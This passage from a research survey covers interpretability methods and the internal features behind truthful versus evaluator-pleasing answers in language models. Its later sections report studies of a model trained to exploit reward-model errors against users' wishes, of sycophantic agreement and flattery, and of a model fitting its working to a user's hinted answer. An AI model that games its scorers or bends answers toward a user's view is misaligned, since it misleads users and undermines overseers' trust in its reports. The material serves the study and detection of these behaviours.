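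Some redundancy appears only after an intervention. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled an important part of a language model, later parts contributed more and made up some of the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Researchers had already found backup attention heads in GPT-2. (Attention heads move information between positions in the text.) The backup heads did little until the researchers disabled the heads that normally did the job. Because the effect of a patch is measured after such compensation, it can understate how much the intact network uses a feature.

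Patching groups of features reveals more, but the number of groups grows quickly. A thousand candidates form 499,500 pairs. Yavuz used groups of only twelve neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the twelve neurons' values with those from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. In 17 of those 28, the group contained at least two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

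*Saturation* causes a different error, which affects attribution patching but not patching itself. Suppose the score is min(1, 2a) at a = 1. Removing a lowers the score from 1 to 0, but attribution patching estimates no effect. Because 2a is well above 1, a small change in a does not change the score, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is (0 − 1) × 0 = 0.

*Integrated gradients*, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. As *a* falls from 1 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second half. The average is 1, so the estimate is −1, which is correct. Averaging does not help with the two copies in the earlier example, where the true effect of removing one feature is zero.

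### How large the errors are

Kramár and colleagues found both saturation and a second kind of error, *cancellation*, in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. A feature can influence the answer directly and also by changing later components, and the two influences may nearly cancel. If the direct influence is 10 and the influence through later components is −9, the true effect is 1. A 10 per cent error that changes −9 to −9.9 reduces the estimate to 0.1. They handled saturation by recalculating the attention step exactly. For cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. Even without these corrections, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other shortcuts they tried.

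*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. An experimenter who kept only the estimated top twenty components would have left it out.

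Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, which a correction at the patched component alone cannot capture. They detect unreliable estimates with the score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|),

where δ is the change in the feature and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the answer score, which describes how the gradient itself changes. A value near 1 means that the leading term the estimate omits is as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, another small language model, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of those whose error exceeded half the true effect. It also flagged 40 per cent of all components, most of them unnecessarily.

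Adding the omitted term, ½δᵀHδ, moved the misranked GPT-2 head up to 12th place. But the correction can increase the error when the change in the feature is large. On one task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18 per cent. The saturated example shows why the steps help. At a = 1, the second derivative of min(1, 2a) is zero, like the first, so a single correction leaves the estimate at zero. Five steps give an estimate of −0.8, much closer to the true −1.

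Researchers also compare methods by the *circuits* they find. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that performs a task nearly as well as the whole network. Makou and colleagues report that a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark from 2025. But in their own tests on a copying task, in models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by the same family of methods recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of equal size found by a slower method, which patches the connections one by one, recovered 79 to 99 per cent. A good average on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will find the right features for a new set of questions.

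Fast methods also disagree with one another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two of them to find the circuit, or set of components, behind each of six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five language models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average between one method's circuits for two different tasks. Scores from different methods therefore cannot be compared, so an experimenter has to use the same method for every question.

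### More than one explanation for the same network

Because of redundancy, there may not even be a single set of features behind an answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to the network's activations so that changing a step had the same result as changing the matching activations.

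When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues note that multiple explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the network does. The overlap test can still work with multiple interpretations, since it does not use what the features mean. Multiple circuits are a bigger problem, because the test compares lists of features, which could differ between circuits.

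Language models can also have very different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-2 work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit got every example right with all other connections switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, about 4% of the 2,351 distinct connections across both. Chen and colleagues argue that the Hydra effect does not explain this result, because the alternative circuits coexist in normal operation and do not appear only after damage.

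A dependence set contains every feature whose alteration changes the answer, so there is exactly one such set once the experimenter has fixed the features, inputs, replacement values and threshold. Circuits of this kind are different, because many of them may each be sufficient for the same task. An overlap of 0.04 for a *single* task is therefore not a reason to distrust dependence sets. Their drawback is that, as in the max(a, b) example, when several circuits would each suffice, altering any single feature may change nothing, and the dependence set may be nearly empty.

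Different lists of features can also come from a shared computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits. The method did detect a real difference in small networks that they had trained to follow two separate rules, where it found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

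The overlap test needs a similar check. After finding the features for the diamond question, the experimenter should patch them as a group while asking about the door. If the answer about the door changes, the two answers have more in common than their separate feature lists show. Comparisons between stages of training need the same caution, because Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads performing a task could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. New features therefore do not necessarily mean a new kind of reporter.

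### Controls for an overlap score

What counts as a high overlap depends heavily on the unit of measurement. When Li and Subramani used whole attention heads and MLP blocks, circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped substantially. With one of their two methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When they used individual neurons, the overlap between most tasks was close to zero, and disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29 points more than disabling another's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. Sparse autoencoder units in one model, Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons. An experimenter could therefore mistake a truthful reporter for a simulator by counting large components, or make the opposite mistake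 by counting neurons.

Paraphrases and unrelated questions provide a scale. Two wordings of the same question should have about the highest overlap the method can detect, and a question about the vault paired with one about arithmetic should have about the lowest. An experimenter could then report

adjusted overlap = (overlap − unrelated) / (paraphrase − unrelated).

Suppose paraphrases have an overlap of 0.80 and unrelated questions 0.30. A raw score of 0.45 for the diamond and the door then rescales to 0.30, and a raw score of 0.75 rescales to 0.90. If paraphrases overlap no more than unrelated questions do, the method is too noisy for the test.

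The threshold can change the measured overlap completely. Suppose one feature affects the diamond answer by 0.9 and the door answer by 0.05, another does the reverse, and a third affects both answers by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap is 0. With a threshold of 0.2, it is 1/3, and with a threshold of 0.01, it is 1. The experimenter should therefore report scores for several thresholds, as Li and Subramani did by selecting between 1 and 30 per cent of the units for each example. Larger sets also overlap more by chance. Two random sets have an expected overlap of about 0.05 if each contains 10 per cent of all features, and about 0.18 if each contains 30 per cent. Comparing the dependence sets with random sets of the same size shows how much of the overlap is due to chance.

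To remove general features, the experimenter must fix a rule in advance, such as excluding any feature that affects the answers to most unrelated questions. Li and Subramani found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which directed most of its attention to the start-of-text marker. After the removal, the baseline for the adjusted score should come from a different set of unrelated questions, because the first set's overlap would be artificially low.

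The unrelated questions must also come from outside the SmartVault. A simulator may use the same footage to answer every question about the vault. If an experimenter used more vault questions to find general features, they would classify the footage features as general and remove the overlap that the test is meant to detect.

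## What truthful answers draw on inside language models

The overlap test predicts that a model reporting what it represents as true will use different features for different questions. Ordinary language models are a good place to look for this pattern because they answer many factual questions correctly and researchers have traced how they do it. Their answers are only a proxy for a truthful reporter's, since an evaluator simulator could have produced the same ones. When a model names the capital of Texas, for example, its answer matches both the truth and what an evaluator would believe. The experiments still show how much of the computation behind a correct answer is specific to the question.

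### How models recall a fact

A simple factual prompt combines a subject with a relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the right continuation is "Apple". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete about 1,200 such prompts each. The models produce their answer at the last position in the text, so the researchers blocked information from chosen words from reaching that position, a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking information from the subject's words in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking information from the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, at earlier layers.

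Further tests suggested that recall takes three steps. MLP blocks in the early layers add facts about the subject to the activations at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last position in the text. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right fact. Geva and colleagues observed this last step in about 70 per cent of predictions.

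The first step retrieves far more information than is necessary to answer the question. For "Iron Man", the subject's activations most strongly suggested words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". If the subject comes first in the prompt, this retrieval is the same for every question about that subject, because it happens before the model has read the relation. Whether two questions about one subject share features depends on the unit being measured. Replacing all the activations at the subject's last token would change both answers, but replacing a unit that encodes a single fact might change only one.

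In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at the final step, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component's output directly raises the score of each possible answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", *subject heads* read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". *Relation heads* read from "country" and raise the scores of many country names. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. "Italy" gets the highest score because it is raised both as a word associated with the Colosseum and as the name of a country, although most of the individual mechanisms could not produce the answer alone.

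Subject heads are the kind of component the test predicts, since they supply information about one subject. Relation heads do much the same thing whatever the subject is. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the most important relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which indicates that these heads carry little information about the subject. Patching between subjects would therefore remove them from the dependence sets, as it would the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found to be involved in questions about capital cities. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

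Subject heads can also respond when they are irrelevant. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still pushes the model toward "basketball". How the experimenter scores the answer determines whether that head belongs in the dependence set. Comparing "USA" with "France" would probably leave it out, but comparing "USA" with "basketball" would include it.

These mechanisms suggest that the test works best on pairs of questions that differ in both subject and relation, since those should overlap least. Two questions with the same relation share relation heads, and two with the same subject share much of the early retrieval. In the SmartVault, "Is the diamond in the room?" and "Is the door locked?" are a better pair than two questions about the diamond. Some overlap may remain even in such pairs, because Chughtai and colleagues found some relation heads that served several relations,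 including one that was important for both sports and countries.

These mechanisms are in different places in different models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP blocks are important in GPT-style models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention to recall facts. An experimenter would have to find the relevant features again for each new model.

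### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Some questions require a model to combine facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They built an attribution graph using a transcoder with 30 million units and grouped the important units by meaning. In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for the word "capital" to promote "Austin".

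They then tested the graph by inhibiting groups of units in the model, setting each unit to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but barely affected a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" units weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas units largely unchanged. When they inhibited the capital-promoting group directly, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

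The most useful intervention for the overlap test swapped one fact for another. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a similar graph, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas units and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate fact specific to the question, while the mechanism for naming a capital worked with either state.

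Counting the groups described here gives a rough idea of how this would affect an overlap score. The Dallas answer uses five: Dallas, Texas, "capital", the group that promotes capitals, and the group that promotes "Austin". The Oakland answer shares two of these and has three of its own, so the overlap is two of eight groups, or 0.25. People formed these groups by hand, so counting individual units could give a quite different score.

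The Dallas example is good evidence that question-specific features can drive an answer, but we can infer little from it about how often they do. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, which could make the answer's dependence on question-specific features look weaker than it is.

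### Components that different tasks share

A language model can use many of the same internal components to produce completely different answers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In the first, the model had to work out which of two named people receives something. Chen and colleagues later used this task to find separate circuits. In the second, the model was given a list of three colored objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to name the color of one of them.

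Merullo and colleagues selected the most important 2 per cent of attention heads for each task. The two circuits shared 25 heads, with four used only for names and three only for colors. The overlap is therefore 25 out of 32, or 0.78, by the same formula that the test uses. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an item from earlier in the text. The tasks differ mainly in how the copying heads find their target. Repetition marks the person to ignore in the name task and the object to look for in the color task.

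The model initially got 49.6 per cent of the color questions right. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the color circuit behave more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the number of shared heads, because the adjustment affected later heads as expected from the name circuit.

An experimenter who treated an overlap of 0.78 as a sign of simulation would have to conclude that GPT-2 simulates an evaluator to name the color of a pencil, which is implausible. Much of this overlap probably comes from the choice of unit, as in Li and Subramani's comparison, since one head can copy "Matthew" in one prompt and "blue" in another. But counting heads does not always produce such overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that the name circuit in the smaller GPT-2 has essentially nothing in common with the circuit for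 choosing a later year.

### A shared direction for truth

Answers to yes-or-no questions may share a feature more specific than copying machinery. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, whatever the topic. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words.

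They found one candidate direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, a method they call *mass-mean probing*. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether similar wording could explain results like these. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish. Probes trained on the activations had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

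The next experiment tested whether the models used the direction. Marks and Tegmark gave a model examples of statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement about a Spanish word. They then added or subtracted the direction they had learned from statements about cities in the activations at the end of the new statement. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.77 for making false statements appear true and 0.90 for making true ones appear false.

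A direction learned from one topic changed answers about another, so the answers to both probably depend on a common feature. However, the size of the effect varied greatly with the method used to find the direction. Logistic regression, a standard way of training probes, gave directions that classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects were only 0.13 and 0.19.

The direction might also represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark used text that made no factual claims to find the direction that separates likely endings from unlikely ones. This likelihood direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the same Spanish statements, perhaps because true statements in that set were also much more probable. Probability cannot explain all the results, since the truth probes also work on negated statements, where true statements tend to be less probable. But Marks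 and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from common belief. This matters more for the overlap test than the confusion with probability, because an evaluator simulator could use a direction for common belief on every question.

### One direction or several

Early probes often failed on sentences containing the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes a 2024 explanation by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who found that models represent truth along two directions. One direction separates true statements from false ones in any sentence. The other also separates them, but its sign flips when the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can therefore learn a mixture of the two.

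Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the direction that reverses explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which the earlier work had examined, each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to be a stage in the computation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a single direction in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where further dimensions added nothing for facts the model knew.

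Researchers disagree about whether such a direction extends beyond simple facts. They usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using ten datasets and four models from the Mistral and Llama families. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset worked well, scoring 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.92 on mathematics for one Mistral model.

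Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset usually scored above 0.5 on another, but rarely did better than a simple measure of the model's confidence in the words it had produced. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall or two tests of common sense. The researchers concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truth and no universal one.

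Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion with seven datasets and three models. They also trained sparse probes, which use as few of the model's activations as possible, and compared the activations that different probes used, which looks like a direct measurement of overlap. Most pairs of tasks overlapped by less than 15 per cent, but two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, overlapped by more than 30 per cent.

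These figures measure overlap between probes, not between dependence sets. If two activations carry the same signal, a sparse probe will tend to use only one of them, so the trivia probe may use one and the biology probe the other. The two probes would then have no activations in common, even if the model used both activations for both subjects. Azizian and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

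Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that language models have both general and specialized truth directions. They tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but almost completely failed on *sycophantic lies*, answers the model had changed to agree with a belief the user stated. A probe trained on every kind of data together worked on each kind.

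| Study | Model | Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | City statements and their negations | Negated statements about Spanish words | 0.96 and 0.99 (accuracy) |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One-step arithmetic | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
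| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Each of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |

The counting result shows that even a small increase in difficulty can prevent transfer. A probe trained directly on lists of five cities scored 0.82, so the activations did contain the answer. The best direction for simple facts also depends on the prompt's wording. It became almost perpendicular to the old one when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting the statement. Experimenters should therefore phrase all their questions the same way before comparing features.

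### Why failed transfer does not settle the matter

A probe can fail on a new task because of how researchers trained it. *U-Space* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, on several benchmarks. Some probes that predict correctness lost between 9.8 and 22.1 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, when tested on a different benchmark. The simple mass-mean direction lost only 1.4 to 4.1 points. The activations apparently contained a signal shared across benchmarks, but probes trained by other methods had relied on features specific to one benchmark.

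Training a probe on the subject it will be tested on does not always give the best results. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

The angle between two probes can be just as misleading, because activations vary along relatively few directions. Two probes may point in different directions in the full space and still classify almost every real example the same way. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the directions in which activations vary most, the similarity between two probes explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary measure. Some of the apparent separation in earlier work may therefore come from the measure used.

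But a probe can work on every topic even if the topics share no feature. Suppose the truth of statements about geography appears only in feature *a*, and the truth of statements about ethics only in feature *b*. Each feature is positive for true statements, negative for false ones, and zero on the other topic. The probe *a* + *b* then classifies both topics perfectly. Similarly, Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all their datasets worked about as well as the sum of separately trained probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction could be a combination of specialized ones. The intervention on Spanish words is harder to explain this way, because its direction came only from statements about cities.

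Probes can also transfer because they detect a superficial feature of the prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transferred perfectly across three subjects in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but notes that the probes may have detected a template shared by all the deceptive prompts.

### Whether answers use the shared signal

Even a genuine shared signal belongs in a dependence set only if altering it changes the answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined information about correctness that several language models represent in similar ways. Removing it changed only 1.5 per cent of predictions, or 5.5 per cent under a looser procedure. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a related gap between the information models represent and the answers they give. A probe for which of two things causes the other transferred to a second dataset with scores of 0.84 and 0.91, but the models often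 failed to express this information in their yes-or-no answers.

Ying and colleagues compared general and specialized directions by adding each to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, specialized directions made the right answer about 5 per cent more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it about 7 per cent less likely. This fits the prediction that truthful answers depend on specialized features, but the support is modest because the effects are small and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which could explain why it made right answers less likely. Adding a direction also tests only whether it can influence an answer, but a dependence set requires evidence that the answer normally relies on it.

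A shared truth feature would raise a truthful reporter's overlap by a little or a lot, depending on which layers the experimenter examines. In the earlier worked example, one such feature would raise the overlap of the truthful reporter that uses separate facts from 0.50 to 5/9, or 0.56. In later layers, though, the model may have reduced the separate facts to a single verdict of true or false. If only the four general features and that verdict still matter, the overlap is 5/5, or 1, and the truthful reporter looks exactly like a simulator.

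Rephrasing the question may help avoid this. To answer "Is the diamond in the room?", the model must give a verdict, as it did for the statements about Spanish words, whereas "Where is the diamond?" requires it to retrieve a fact, as in the Dallas example. Retrieving the fact may not use a truth direction. An experimenter could compare the overlap for the two forms of each question, and measure it in layers before the verdict appears.

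Removing general features would also remove a truth direction that every question uses, but it could miss features that the model uses only for certain skills. If the unrelated questions are about arithmetic, they will not reveal which features the model uses for every question about what a camera shows. Those features would remain in the count and raise a truthful reporter's overlap. Some of the unrelated questions should therefore require the same skill as the vault questions, such as reading footage of a different building.

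## What answers fitted to an evaluator draw on

Under the overlap test, an evaluator simulator should also use the same features whatever the question. The most relevant evidence comes from models whose answers visibly shift toward someone else's view, such as a user's stated opinion or the preferences of an automated scorer. Researchers have traced several of these cases inside the network and found both shared and question-specific features.

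### A model trained to please its scorers

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human judgments to score the first one's responses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it represented as scoring highly with reward models, even where users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors, leaving the other five out of this stage of training.

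The model also began to exploit the five held-out errors. When it had just read about new errors in a news article, it exploited those too, and did so more often than it followed preferences that similar articles attributed to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Without the invented documents, the same training produced much less of this behavior. The model was therefore using information about its scorers, so it resembles an evaluator simulator more than a model with 47 separate habits would.

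Lindsey and colleagues looked for that information inside the model, using a transcoder with 10 million units. One unit responded almost exclusively to text about the invented errors. It was also active in all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers presented as dialogue between a person and an assistant, whatever the topic. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one of them, a request for a poem. (One of the invented errors concerned poems.) Five related units were active in between 19 and 100 per cent of the dialogues, but in at most 3 per cent of the plain texts. Marks and colleagues found something similar with a sparse autoencoder, where two units for reward-model errors were active at the start of the assistant's turn in 96 and 91 per cent of generic chats.

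To test whether the model used these units, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them and observed how its responses changed.

| Behavior | Rewarded in training? | Before | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
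| Naming the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The same group of units for reward-model errors influenced responses about poems, law schools and soup, together with units specific to each topic. For poems, the error units and units for poetry jointly promoted units for adding an afterthought. For law schools, the error units and units for law jointly promoted phrases such as "by the way", along with units for emergencies and voting.

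Chocolate was a partial exception. The strongest influences on that answer came from recipe units that promoted "chocolate" directly, bypassing the units for reward-model errors. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training created a "hardwired" habit alongside the general strategy. A model with many such habits could score well with its evaluators while using few features in common across questions.

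Even the shared strategy would not necessarily produce a high overlap. The poem response uses roughly four groups of units: dialogue, reward-model errors, poetry and afterthoughts. The law response uses roughly six: dialogue, reward-model errors, law, phrases such as "by the way", emergencies and voting. They share two of eight groups, an overlap of 0.25, which matches the rough figure for the Dallas and Oakland answers. Treating afterthoughts and "by the way" as one group raises it to 3/7, or 0.43. These counts are as rough as the earlier ones, but they show how the overlap can be low even when answers share a few important evaluator features, because many of the other features are topical.

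Patching between dialogues could also miss a feature that is always active, as it missed the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's questions about capitals. A rule that excludes general features would remove it too. Both methods would therefore discard the features that make the model please its evaluator. Varying what the evaluator wants while keeping the question fixed would avoid this.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way and examined it with an existing sparse autoencoder. They found a unit with a different pattern of activity. It became active where the model exploited an error, whether by quoting a country's population, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. This suggests a common mechanism, but the evidence is weaker than for Claude because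 the same unit responded to chemistry terms in the original model, and they report no experiment that altered it.

### Working backward from a user's answer

An evaluator can also influence an answer through features specific to one problem. Lindsey and colleagues gave the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

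The attribution graph contained units for the user's suggested answer of 4, the upcoming multiplication by 5, and the division of 4 by 5 to get 0.8. Inhibiting these units moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the written working consistently changed to end at that answer. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

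Most of the units in the harder case would be useless for a hinted question about history, so the two answers might have few units in common. They might share whatever directs the model's attention to the hint. The graph could not show this, because the method takes the network's attention patterns as given and does not trace their causes.

### The attention heads that carry an opinion

Patching individual attention heads can fill this gap. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. They chose multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. They then patched activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, always at the last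 position in the prompt.

As a control, they also patched into a run with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. The model's answer changed too, but only because the right answer had a new letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching began to undo the effect of the opinion at around layer 12, but not the effect of the swapped letters until layer 17. Information about the user's opinion therefore reached the last position several layers before the model settled on an answer.

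A few heads in the earlier layers carried most of this information. The questions were chosen so that the model always agreed with the user, and patching the four most important heads reduced the rate of agreement from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent. More heads contributed in the other two models tested, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The heads that later retrieved the answer worked in much the same way with or without an opinion, so an experimenter would expect them to contribute to both truthful and sycophantic answers.

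Chen and colleagues next checked whether the early "opinion heads" stayed the same when they changed the questions or the way the user expressed an opinion. For each new format, they counted how many of the ten most important early heads were also among the ten from the original experiment. These counts convert directly into the overlap measure.

| New format | Heads shared, out of ten | Overlap |
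|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with no listed options | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| User objects after the model's first answer and proposes another | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| User describes the wrong answer without using any of its words | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| User objects and asks "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The model has 544 heads in these layers, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. The first three results are good evidence that a stated opinion affects the model's answers to different questions through a common route. The third also makes it unlikely that the heads merely copy words. The last shows that the route depends on the kind of pressure. When the user expressed doubt without suggesting an alternative, several of the newly important heads carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

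The overlap of 0.67 between whole heads matters because patching these heads restored answers that an opinion had changed, but had little effect when only the letters changed. The overlap would mean little on its own, since Merullo and colleagues found 0.78 for two tasks that involved no evaluator. But one head can carry different information for different questions. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Opinion heads raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as answer-retrieval heads did. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mainly a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later layers resolve using the rest of the prompt. It is still unknown whether that reference occupies the same features for every question.

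Most of this route was present before the model learned to act as an assistant. The base Llama-3.1-8B shared seven of its ten most important opinion heads with the assistant version. The assistant's ten had an average effect of 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the original answer. The same heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model. The effects of the answer-retrieval heads hardly changed, so later training strengthened the influence of a stated opinion without much altering how the model retrieves answers.

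### Different kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy also includes flattery, which has little to do with whether an answer is right. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They found a direction for each behavior by mass-mean probing, using one set of arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts.

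In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Praise had a largely separate direction throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the direction for praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rate of another behavior by 7.9.

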